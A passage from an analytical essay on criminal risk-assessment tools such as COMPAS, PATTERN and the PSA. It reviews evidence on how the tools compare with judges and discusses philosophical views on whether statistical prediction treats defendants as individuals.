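Stevenson and Mayson compared the harms of detention and crime with a survey that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been jailed or been victims of crime. On these figures, a month's detention is justified only if it is expected to prevent at least as much harm as an aggravated assault causes.

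No existing tool identifies people who are that dangerous over so short a period. In a study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, only 2.5% of defendants in the highest risk group were arrested again for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such arrest. Arrests miss some violence, so the number jailed to prevent one violent crime is presumably lower, and some violent crimes are much worse than an assault. But these corrections would have to be very large to close the gap.

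### How many people to detain for each crime prevented

Psychiatric researchers define the number needed to detain as 1 divided by the share of flagged people who go on to offend. If one flagged person in four would offend, a court has to detain four people to prevent one from offending.

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, calculated how many of the people flagged by nine widely used tools, including the VRAG, Static-99 and the LSI-R, went on to offend. They combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people, and counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. Of those flagged by tools for predicting violence, 41% were later violent, and the median number needed to detain was two, meaning two people detained for each one who would be violent. For tools that predict sexual offences, 23% of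 those flagged offended, or about four people detained for each offender. For tools that predict offending in general, 52% offended.

The same research found that the tools are much better at identifying people who are safe to release. Among those rated low risk for violence, 91% were not violent, so about ten could go free for each violent act. However, only 36% of the people who were never violent had been rated low risk.

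Estimates of the number needed to detain vary widely. A review published in 2001 had put it at six for violence, although violence was almost as common in its samples. The number can be far higher where violence is rare. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* tested a screening tool on 13,806 patients discharged from hospital, using sex, age, previous convictions, and alcohol and drug abuse. About 1% of the patients it flagged had a conviction for violence within a year, so hospitals would have had to detain about 100 to prevent one conviction. (Its developers intended it as the first step of an assessment, mainly to rule people out.)

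*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports an argument by the psychiatrist George Szmukler that a better tool would not remove the difficulty. If 10 of 1,000 patients will be violent, and a tool flags 90% of them and clears 90% of the rest, it will flag nine violent patients and 99 others. The hospital would then have to detain 12 people to stop one from being violent.

The headline number can mislead because it leaves out the length of detention. Fazel and colleagues followed people for about four years on average, so preventing the violence they counted would have meant detaining two people for about four years each, or roughly 100 months in total. The 40 defendants in the COMPAS example would have spent 40 months in jail between them. The populations and outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but detaining fewer people does not mean a smaller loss of liberty.

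The number of people restricted for each violent person is also an average across everyone flagged, and it is higher for those just above the threshold. A 9% threshold would restrict 536 of the VRAG patients, of whom 186 were violent, or about three restricted for each violent patient. In category 3, the lowest category restricted, the number is more than eight.

Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using the tools as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release, because too many flagged people never offend. Whether 41% is too low depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would not offend, compared with releasing someone who would. They acknowledged this elsewhere in the paper, calling the balance between detaining people on a forecast and protecting the public "primarily" a political matter.

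### Starr's two replies to the revolvers

Starr would choose the gun with one bullet, but she thinks the revolvers are a poor analogy for two reasons. First, the prisoner knows the only variable that matters, the number of bullets, whereas risk tools leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Second, nobody would think it unfair or harmful to the gun with five bullets to choose the other one. But a person who goes to prison because poverty or sex raised his score is harmed, and Starr says the state has treated him as "the human equivalent of a loaded gun".

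The first reply is about precision, and it does not show that acting on a weak forecast is irrational. The number of bullets leaves much of the outcome unexplained too, because death also depends on which chamber is in line with the barrel. If equal numbers of people played with each gun, the correlation between gun and death would be 0.67, and by the measure Starr applied to risk tools, the number of bullets would explain 44% of the variation in who died. The figure for the LSI-R is 12%, so Starr is right that the revolvers are much more informative than the tools.

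Now suppose one gun has three bullets and the other has two. The number of bullets now explains only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, and the AUC is 0.59, which is worse than most risk tools achieve. A sensible prisoner still takes the gun with two. A weak forecast improves decisions less than a strong one, but it is still worth using when nothing better is available.

A judge may have something better than a group's rate to go on, because he can hear about Pratt's job offer or his grudge, whereas the prisoner cannot find out which chamber is next. Starr makes a related point about efficiency, in reply to defenders who argue that individual precision does not matter because even rough forecasts will improve the use of prison places when averaged over many cases. She answers that the tools replace judges' predictions, not chance, and that judges may capture more of the variation. This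 reply is sound, but it would lose its force if judges turned out to predict worse than the tools.

Starr's second reply is about fairness. A statistic can be a good reason for a private choice without being enough to justify what the state does to a person. The prisoner with the revolvers chooses for himself and bears the consequences, while a court's errors harm someone else. Starr adds that she would also rather drive on a highway where 0.18% of drivers were drunk than on one where 2% were. The Supreme Court nevertheless found the same difference between young women and young men too small to justify treating them differently in a law on alcohol.

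The penny example does not answer this reply, and more precise forecasts would not either. Mossman writes that he agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, but that their objection is moral or legal and has nothing to do with the precision of risk assessments.

The threshold rule can accommodate the moral objection by giving false positives more weight. Meyerson's *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* rejects two arguments that play down the problem of false positives, and argues that a mistaken restriction of liberty is the worse of the two errors. In the rule, this means that *F* is larger than *M* and the threshold is above 50%. A stronger version of the objection does not fit the rule. The title of Steadman's (1980) essay on confining people as dangerous, *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, expresses the complaint as a matter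 of rights. If harmless people have a right not to be confined, the state may not be allowed to override it for any benefit to others, however large, whereas in the rule a large enough *M* outweighs any fixed *F*.

Meehl, who helped to devise the revolver example, had argued earlier that a high group rate is not sufficient for confinement. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) noted that background data could already pick out groups in which 50% to 80% of members would commit crimes within a short time. They argued that if protecting society were enough to justify confinement, the state should lock up everyone in those groups, including people who had done nothing. They thought guilt separates a convicted offender from equally dangerous people. They also warned lawyers not to assume that predicting an individual's behaviour is fundamentally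 different from predicting by statistics.

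## How risk tools compare with judges' own predictions

Premise 4 is that some available way of deciding avoids the defect of relying on group rates. A judge's unaided forecast for Owen Pratt does not clearly avoid it, because the judge also draws on experience of other people. Starr quotes the psychologists Mark Cunningham and Thomas Reidy, who call the contrast between individualised and group methods "a false dichotomy".

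Defenders of risk tools reply to critics that judges predict anyway, so a tool should be compared with an unaided judge rather than with certainty. Starr disputes the two factual claims on which this defence depends. The first is that the tools predict better than judges do. The second is that a judge who receives a score replaces their own forecast with a better one and otherwise decides as before.

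### Formulas and clinicians

The debate about accuracy goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared clinical judgment, in which a person weighs the facts without a fixed formula, with formulas that combine the facts in the same way for everyone. He reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. In nearly all of them, the formulas were at least as accurate as the clinicians.

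Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Pratt's job offer might be a fact of this kind. But clinicians may see exceptions that aren't real. In a passage that Starr quotes, Meehl imagined a clinician insisting that a case is unlike those in the table, and asked "Why should we care whether you think this one is different".

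*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) is the best-known test of Meehl's thesis. It reviews 136 studies, published between 1945 and 1994, that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment and met its inclusion criteria. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties.

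Starr's complaint is that only five of the 136 studies concern recidivism. The others deal with matters such as medical diagnosis and business failure. Starr went through the five and found little in them to support modern sentencing tools:

- A 1983 study found formulas better on some measures of reoffending in general, but individual decision-makers better at predicting violence.
- A 1968 study of juveniles on probation found a statistical table slightly more accurate than two clinicians, but less accurate than a forecast that every one of them would reoffend.
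- A 1955 study found a large advantage for the formula. Its strongest item, however, was a clinician's verdict on the offender's "social development pattern", with categories such as "ne'er-do-well" and "floater". The human forecasts came from four psychiatrists and four sociologists who worked in a parole system in the 1940s.
- A 1984 study of a small Canadian sample treated the parole board's decisions as if they were forecasts. A board can refuse parole for reasons other than risk, as the researchers themselves pointed out.
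- A 1977 study also used parole decisions, but included only people the board had released, so there were no refusals to check.

Starr also makes a statistical point that applies well beyond these five. Researchers often calculate significance as if every forecast were independent, even when a handful of clinicians made all of them. If eight people make several hundred forecasts, a poor overall result may only mean that a couple of the eight were bad at forecasting.

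A later study has a more basic flaw because it measured accuracy by agreement with a risk tool. In 2011, researchers showed more than a thousand federal probation officers a video about one offender and asked them to rate his risk. They then trained the officers in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, the federal probation service's own tool, gave them its score for the man and asked them to rate him again. The researchers reported that the officers had become more accurate, but this result was close to guaranteed because the officers had been given the score they were judged against.

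Starr's main argument is about the information available to judges and to risk tools. In most of this research, the clinician and the formula work from similar facts and differ only in how they weigh them. A sentencing judge, however, has heard the whole case and seen the defendant, while a tool like Missouri's uses a short list of recorded traits. Starr thinks the formula might still predict better than the judge, but the studies available in 2014 had not tested this.

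More information does not always improve predictions, though. Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner built models of reoffending in 1987 by adding groups of facts in stages. Chance would have classified 57% of the felons in their study correctly. Facts about the crime raised the figure to 67%, and criminal history raised it to 70%. Adding employment, education, marital status, drug use and mental health left it at 70%. Starr uses this result to argue that legislatures could drop the most objectionable variables from the tools with little loss of accuracy. The result is also a problem for her other argument, because a defendant's work and family life are among the things a judge knows and a short formula leaves out.

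### People and formulas with the same facts

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) removed the difference in knowledge. They took 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later records were public, and wrote a short description of each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. They paid 400 people recruited online to read 50 descriptions each and predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

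The participants were right about 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65%. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of the 20 people who had read about each defendant, it was right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well as COMPAS.

After each answer, participants in the experiment learned whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so this feedback soon let participants work out roughly how often to say yes. A judge may never learn what became of Pratt, and is more likely to hear about defendants who reoffended. This difference weakens the experiment as evidence that untrained intuition matches an expensive algorithm, which is how many people have read it.

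In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid under similar conditions. In three other datasets the algorithms beat the participants, and the gap was especially wide when participants received no immediate feedback. The algorithms also did better when both sides had a longer list of risk factors, the condition in which Starr would expect people to gain. The participants were members of the public reading summaries, so the experiment cannot show what a judge learns in a courtroom.

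*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela and colleagues, 2025) compared how well laypeople and professionals predicted whether people who had left Catalan prisons would return for a violent crime within two years. The laypeople were recruited online. The professional group consisted of students and practitioners of criminology, social work and data science, including staff who use RisCanvi. Both groups tended to overestimate the risk. Both became more accurate after seeing a forecast from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, and the professional group did better than the laypeople.

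Overestimating risk matters even if a judge ranks defendants in the right order. Suppose a judge would detain anyone with a risk of reoffending above 50%, and estimates a group's risk at 60% when 35% of its members reoffend. The judge will detain all of them, even though the group's actual rate is below the judge's own threshold. A calibrated tool could correct this error without using any information about the defendant that the judge lacks.

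### New York's judges and the missing outcomes

Real judges' predictions are harder to test than volunteers'. Researchers can look up what a defendant did after a judge released him, but they can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It could make either the judge or the model look more accurate than it should. For example, a judge may jail a man whom the model would have released because the judge noticed something alarming that the records omit, and the model's mistake then stays hidden.

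In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around part of this problem with data on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others.

Invented numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss a court date. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 80, and 14 of them miss one. The researchers use the model to pick the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. Because the judge released those ten, their outcomes are on record. If seven of them missed court, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free and 11 missed dates, compared with the stricter judge's 14. The model would then have chosen whom to jail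 better than the stricter judge did. The method can only test jailing more people, and it relies on the two judges having similar defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the model decided every case. To do this, they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. In one simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

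"Crime" here mostly means a missed court date, since New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight when setting bail. A judge who also considered violence, or a defendant's children, would seem to predict poorly on this measure, but would be pursuing a different goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and the model still did better than the judges.

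They trained a second model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour. It outperformed the judges. If judges were making good use of information missing from the records, a model trained only on the records should have done worse. Much of what made judges depart from their own usual patterns seems to have been noise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined American bail judges who overrode a tool's recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. So some cases do include facts that justify overriding the tool, and a minority of judges can recognise them.

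Kleinberg and colleagues trained their New York model, a machine-learning system, on a very large local dataset. Most courts use simple points systems instead, so the New York results do not show that PATTERN or the PSA would perform as well. Starr's statement that no persuasive evidence favours formulas over judges was fair in 2014 but is now out of date for bail. It holds up better for the tools that sentencing courts use, because nobody has run an equally strong comparison in sentencing.

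### Whether a score only replaces a forecast

A tool that predicts better than a judge could still do more than improve the judge's forecast. Starr describes a "So what else is new?" defence of these tools, which holds that a score only makes judges' predictions more accurate, because judges have always sentenced partly on risk and have probably relied on youth, sex and poverty without mentioning it. Starr concedes that judges might already give these traits too much weight, and that nobody had tested whether they do.

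She answers that a score may also change how much weight judges give to risk relative to the other aims of sentencing, above all giving people what they deserve. Judges know that forecasting is difficult, so many may discount their own hunches. A number that looks scientific can remove that doubt. It can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards itself even when people distrust it. Elected judges also have a political reason to follow the score, because releasing someone whom the state has labelled high risk is hard to defend if he offends again.

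Starr tested this on 83 criminal law students, who recommended sentences of up to 20 years for two fictional thieves. Each had stolen jewellery worth $100,000 and had one minor conviction for underage drinking. Robert was a married, middle-aged executive at a jewellery chain. He had gradually taken pieces from its shops and replaced them with fakes because he was worried about paying for his daughters' education. William was 21, unemployed, alcoholic and recently evicted from his parents' home. He was looking for work in a shopping centre when he saw an open display case and grabbed what he could.

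Someone thinking about blame might well punish Robert more, for planning his crime and deceiving customers, while someone thinking about future crime would worry more about William. All the students read the same facts, but about half also read that a prediction instrument rated Robert low risk and William moderate to high.

| Students' sentences | Without scores (43) | With scores (40) |
|---|---|---|
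| Longer for Robert (low risk) | 17 | 8 |
| Same for both | 13 | 9 |
| Longer for William (higher risk) | 13 | 23 |

The scores reversed the more common ordering of the two men's sentences. They raised William's average sentence by about 0.8 years and lowered Robert's by about 0.9, a relative shift of about 20 months against William. The average sentence was five years. The students who saw the scores had no new information about either man except the formula's result, so the most likely explanation is that the scores made them care more about risk.

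Starr's experiment was small, and she calls its results tentative. Students who read four paragraphs may also be more suggestible than experienced judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) later ran a related experiment with 340 judges, reported in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. The same risk information made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. So the judges, like the students, did not simply replace their own prediction with the tool's, at least in a written case.

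The best evidence from actual sentencing comes from Virginia. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared felony sentences before and after the state adopted its risk tool. Sentences became longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

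Stevenson and Doleac trace part of the disappointing result to age. Young defendants reoffend more, so the tool scores them as risky, but Virginia's judges went on giving them lenient sentences. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because people blame the young less. Pratt gets 28 of his 44 PATTERN points for being under 30, so a judge who thought his youth reduced his blame would be deliberately setting aside most of the score.

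A researcher who sees only that judges are lenient with a high-risk group may mistake a deliberate choice for a failure to predict risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

### The Dane County trial

In a before-and-after comparison, some other change in the courts can look like an effect of the tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the PSA, a pretrial tool that many American counties use. The PSA takes nine facts, eight about criminal history and the current charge and one about age. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a yes/no flag for violence. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation about bail.

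*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and that the numbers determined whether the judge's file included the PSA, which made its inclusion effectively random. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and also had other information, including the defendant's ties to the community, which state law requires judges to consider. In each case the main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

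Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. Scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new offences, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

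The PSA made little difference to the outcomes that mattered to the county. New offences occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues offered two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court if released on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have changed very little.

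The county began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody on 3 January 2020, as soon as the trial ended and without waiting for these findings, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

A null effect on crime does not show whether the judges' decisions became more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the latest published analysis of the trial, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They counted two kinds of error, a signature bond for someone who then offended and cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind cannot be observed directly, because no one sees what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The same problem arose in New York.

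Random assignment lets us compare judges' errors with and without the PSA, even though we can't observe how defendants required to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose 100 defendants have judges who see the PSA and 100 have judges who do not, and each group receives 75 signature bonds. With the PSA, 15 of the 75 offend and 60 do not. Without it, 16 offend and 59 do not. Because the groups were formed by chance, each contains about the same number of people, *N*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judges therefore wrongly required bail from *N* − 60 people with the PSA and *N* − 59 without it. Adding the people who offended on signature bonds brings the total errors to *N* − 45 and *N* − 43. Judges with the PSA made two fewer errors, whatever *N* is.

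In the real data, the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5% when they could. About 25% of defendants in both groups had to post bail, but the scores led judges to require it from somewhat different people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the recommendation would have done with no judge. No group in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, so they could only calculate a range. If the PSA would have required bail but the judge released the person, the outcome is known. If the PSA would have released the person but the judge required bail, it is unknown. Even so, the recommendation would clearly have produced more unnecessary bail than the judges did. Judges do better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads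 to a new offence. Below that ratio, it is unclear which does better, and the data don't show the recommendation doing better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. For violent offences, the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives a threshold of 0.35, so on that outcome judges do better even if a wrongful release is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail.

This is the strongest evidence that judges can beat a tool, but much of the judges' advantage comes from where the county set its threshold for cash bail. The county's rule recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while only 25% of defendants went on to offend, so it was bound to require bail from many people who would not have offended. A higher threshold on the same scores would have produced fewer unnecessary bail orders but missed more offenders. The comparison shows that the county's rule did worse than its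 judges, but not that judges rank defendants better than the PSA.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a better way to combine judges' decisions with the PSA. They concluded that judges should see the PSA only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, but this reduced errors by only about one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and prompted it to decide. It required unnecessary bail even more often than the judges did. This result comes from one early general-purpose model with a short prompt, so it is weak evidence about systems that developers train on court outcomes.

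The interim data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The effect of a score may also depend on which judges receive it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County records to simulate additional judges with various biases in how they respond to scores. It then measured how far those biases would shift the trial's estimate.

### The same tool in Utah

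The lab ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from it. Utah's judges make the first bail decision on paper, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they choose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. Unlike the judge Starr describes, they have not had a chance to assess the individual and the complete facts at this stage.

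These judges were much harsher than the recommendation, the opposite of what happened in Dane County. They released 18% of defendants without bail when they didn't have the PSA and 24% when they did. The PSA's scores work the same way everywhere, though each place sets its own rules for turning them into recommendations. Whether the PSA makes a court more lenient evidently depends on how that court was deciding before.

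The cases in which judges did not see the PSA allow a rough comparison of what each side noticed, because the researchers still know what the PSA would have recommended. These are the shares of defendants whom police arrested again within two years:

| Judge's decision, without the PSA | PSA would have recommended release | PSA would not have recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | 9.8% | 17.4% |
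| Bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

In each column, rearrest rates were four to six percentage points higher among defendants who had to post bail than among those the judge released, so the judges had apparently picked up something that the recommendation missed. In each row, among defendants whom the judges had treated alike, rearrest rates differed by eight or nine points depending on the recommendation. The recommendation seems to have been slightly more informative than the judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw rates cannot show which decisions were correct. Judges may have required bail because a charge was serious, not because they expected another offence, and bail can itself change what a person does.

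Releasing more people did not lead to a clear rise in crime. Combining the published figures gives a rearrest rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Imai and colleagues' analysis, whether judges decided better with the PSA depends on how much harm one thinks bail does to defendants. If it does a lot of harm, the judges who saw the PSA did better, mainly because they used bail less. If it does little harm, the answer is often unclear.

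The value of a decision also depends on how it would change the defendant's behaviour, which ordinary risk scores do not measure. Two defendants may be equally likely to offend if released, but bail would stop only one of them. Imai and colleagues want tools to estimate what a defendant would do under each possible decision, though they have not built one.

Scores have had larger effects in some places. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines Travis County, Texas. A 2018 working-paper version reported that adopting the scores increased release without a cash payment and reduced detention before trial, mostly among poor defendants. Violent offending before trial did not rise, though there were signs that other offences rose slightly.

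### What is left of premise 4

Defenders of risk tools are mostly right about accuracy, but they claim too much when they generalise about all tools. Given the same facts, a decent formula predicts at least as well as people and usually somewhat better. The New York results indicate that a good model can outperform experienced judges even when the judges have more facts. But a crude score with a badly placed cut-off, like the one used in Dane County, can do worse than the judges it advises. A court that wants to rely on formulas being more accurate than judges needs evidence about its own tool and judges.

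The claim that scores only replace worse predictions is weaker. In Virginia and in both experiments with invented cases, scores changed sentences in ways that better predictions alone do not explain well. Starr's concern is strongest in sentencing, where judges must weigh risk against what the defendant deserves. At a bail hearing, the law already requires the judge to predict, so a score has fewer other considerations to displace. In the two bail trials, decisions changed modestly and there was no clear change in crime. Judges often override scores, usually without improving on them, and judges in Virginia became less interested in them over time.

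Even so, premise 4 fails if the alternative to a risk tool is a judge's own forecast, which has no error rate that a defendant could challenge. A court could avoid relying on other people's records altogether only by making no forecast.

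## What it means to treat a defendant as an individual

Someone who accepts that judges often predict worse than formulas may still think it wrong to keep Owen Pratt in prison because 59% of earlier men in his category reoffended. This objection takes premise 3 as the moral claim that a decision that takes away a person's liberty must rest on something about that person. Critics often call this the right to be treated as an individual. The philosopher Jorgensen remarks in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that "it isn't clear what it is a right to, exactly".

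Two more invented defendants show why the answer matters. Daniel Reeve is in federal prison for a fraud he committed to pay gambling debts. The fifteen facts recorded about him match Pratt's, so he too has 44 PATTERN points. Two years ago he stopped gambling and broke with the friends he gambled with, and he now runs a weekly meeting for other prisoners who gamble. The meeting is not an approved programme, so it does not change his score.

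Nina Cole is awaiting sentencing for theft in a state court that uses the LSI-R. She scores higher on it than another defendant with the same history because her father has a criminal record. Cole objects that her score includes something her father did, whereas Reeve objects that his leaves out something he did himself.

### A ban on generalising

Under the strictest version of the right, officials may not judge anyone by what other people have done. Reeve and Cole would then both have a valid complaint, because the 59% comes from other men's records and Cole's extra points come from her father's record.

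However, no forecast could satisfy this rule. Reeve's meetings bear on his future only if people who give up gambling tend to give up the stealing that paid for it, and that is a generalisation about gamblers. A parole board that followed the rule would therefore have to ignore his reform as well as his score. The law professor Frederick Schauer defended this kind of generalisation in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Cunningham and Reidy made a similar point when they rejected the contrast between individualised and group methods.

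The ban would also condemn much harmless behaviour. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a crowded grocery store and expects help from a stranger in uniform. The child judges the stranger entirely by the group the uniform suggests, and she does nothing wrong. Beeghly adds that reducing people to numbers is not always an insult. The US government did it to Japanese American families when it sent them to internment camps in 1942, but teachers also do it when they grade anonymously, because it is fairer.

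A ban on judging people by their group is more plausible when officials can safely wait to see how each person behaves. In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff refused to serve anyone who looked gay. Beeghly interprets the leaflets of a local gay rights group, the Janus Society, as a demand that staff judge customers by how they actually behaved. The staff could easily have done so by serving everyone and throwing out anyone who caused trouble. To do the same, a parole board would have to release every prisoner and see who caused trouble.

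### All the relevant information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more workable version in his 2011 article "We Are All Different". He argued that officials treat someone as an individual when they use all the relevant information about that person that they can reasonably get. Statistics count as information, so a board can use Reeve's score. But if the board could learn about the gambling meetings by asking a member of staff, it must do that too. By the same reasoning, a board that refused to look at the score would also fail to treat him as an individual.

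More information will not always help the prisoner. If a guard reports that Pratt means to settle a grudge, and the board keeps him in prison because of it, the board has treated him more as an individual than when it knew only his score. Jorgensen notes that Lippert-Rasmussen himself warned that treating people more personally can mean treating them worse, and that it is in tension with the principle that the law should apply equally to all.

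Under this version, if the children of offenders reoffend more than other people with the same history, Cole's father's record is relevant and the judge should take it into account. Many people would call that the opposite of treating her as an individual.

Whether a fact is relevant is also an empirical question. Surprisingly, facts about work, education and mental health did not improve Petersilia and Turner's forecasts. If Reeve's reform were equally uninformative, he would have no complaint under Lippert-Rasmussen's version. Nobody has collected data on what happens to fraudsters who run gambling meetings in prison, so the board would have to use its own judgment.

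### What people have made of their lives

Reeve's complaint seems to be about more than missing information, because the board has overlooked the thing he has worked hardest to change. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, explains why that might matter. He argues that people's individuality deserves respect because they are autonomous, meaning they can shape their own lives. Treating someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how they have shaped their life. He calls this the character condition.

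Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, compares ignoring such evidence to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. He also gives an example close to Reeve's case, in which an applicant for a job or for admission to the bar is rejected because of a criminal record despite obvious signs of rehabilitation. On Eidelson's account, the rejection is demeaning as well as possibly irrational or unfair.

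PATTERN takes some account of choices. Pratt and Reeve each have three points taken off for completing an approved programme, and the 16 points for their criminal history also reflect things they chose to do. The points depend on how well each fact predicts reoffending, which is compatible with Eidelson's requirement, because he asks only for reasonable weight. But PATTERN can give no weight to a choice that the form does not record.

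Eidelson adds an agency condition, which requires that a prediction about someone's choices leave room for them to choose differently. A 59% risk leaves plenty of room, but practitioners in Hannah-Moffat's interviews tended to replace the statistic with the phrase "high-risk offender", which leaves less room for a different choice.

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, warns that algorithms may treat people as predestined to commit crime because of factors such as parental neglect or relatives' criminality. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, argues that risk tools turn the autonomous individual of criminal law into "merely a predicted object". Both criticisms are strongest when officials treat a probability as a fixed trait.

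Eidelson's account gives Cole less support. She didn't choose her father, but Eidelson allows officials to draw inferences from facts a person didn't choose. They fail to respect her only if they rely on those facts and neglect evidence of her own choices, so a judge who considers both has respected her.

He argues that respect sometimes requires attention to unchosen facts. University teachers are more likely to respond to white men who approach them for mentoring. A Black woman with as many mentors as a white man has therefore probably shown more initiative, and an admissions committee that doesn't know her race will underestimate her. Courts could apply the same reasoning to arrests. If police stop people in one neighbourhood far more often than in another, identical arrest records from the two may reflect different conduct, and a judge would need to know the neighbourhood to interpret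 them.

Beeghly concludes that Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts both avoid absurd results such as condemning the lost child, but that neither fully explains when and why stereotyping is wrong. Cole's case supports that conclusion, since a judge could satisfy both accounts and still sentence her more harshly because of her father.

### Paying for what other people did

In a 1979 article on statistical prediction and individual judgment, the legal scholar Barbara Underwood argued that predictors beyond a person's control "present the greatest threat to individual autonomy". Cole, for example, cannot change her father's record. Underwood also saw a danger in predictors that people can change, because they penalise lawful behaviour and pressure people to behave differently. Risk Matrix 2000, the British tool that Cooke criticised, counts it against a man if he has never lived with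 a partner for two years, and few people would want the state to influence that choice.

Jorgensen develops this concern into a theory of the right. She first considers the philosopher Antony Duff's view that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. This presumption protects people who have done nothing, but it offers little to Pratt, Reeve and Cole, whose convictions have already defeated it. Jorgensen thinks convicted people still have a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. On her view, wrongdoing by some people does not make it fairer to impose extra burdens on others who resemble them.

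She draws three conditions from this for any fact that officials use as a predictor in criminal law:

- People must be able to control it.
- The state must be open about using it, so that people can act on that knowledge and criticise the rule.
- Any unavoidable extra burden must bring larger benefits to the same people who bear it.

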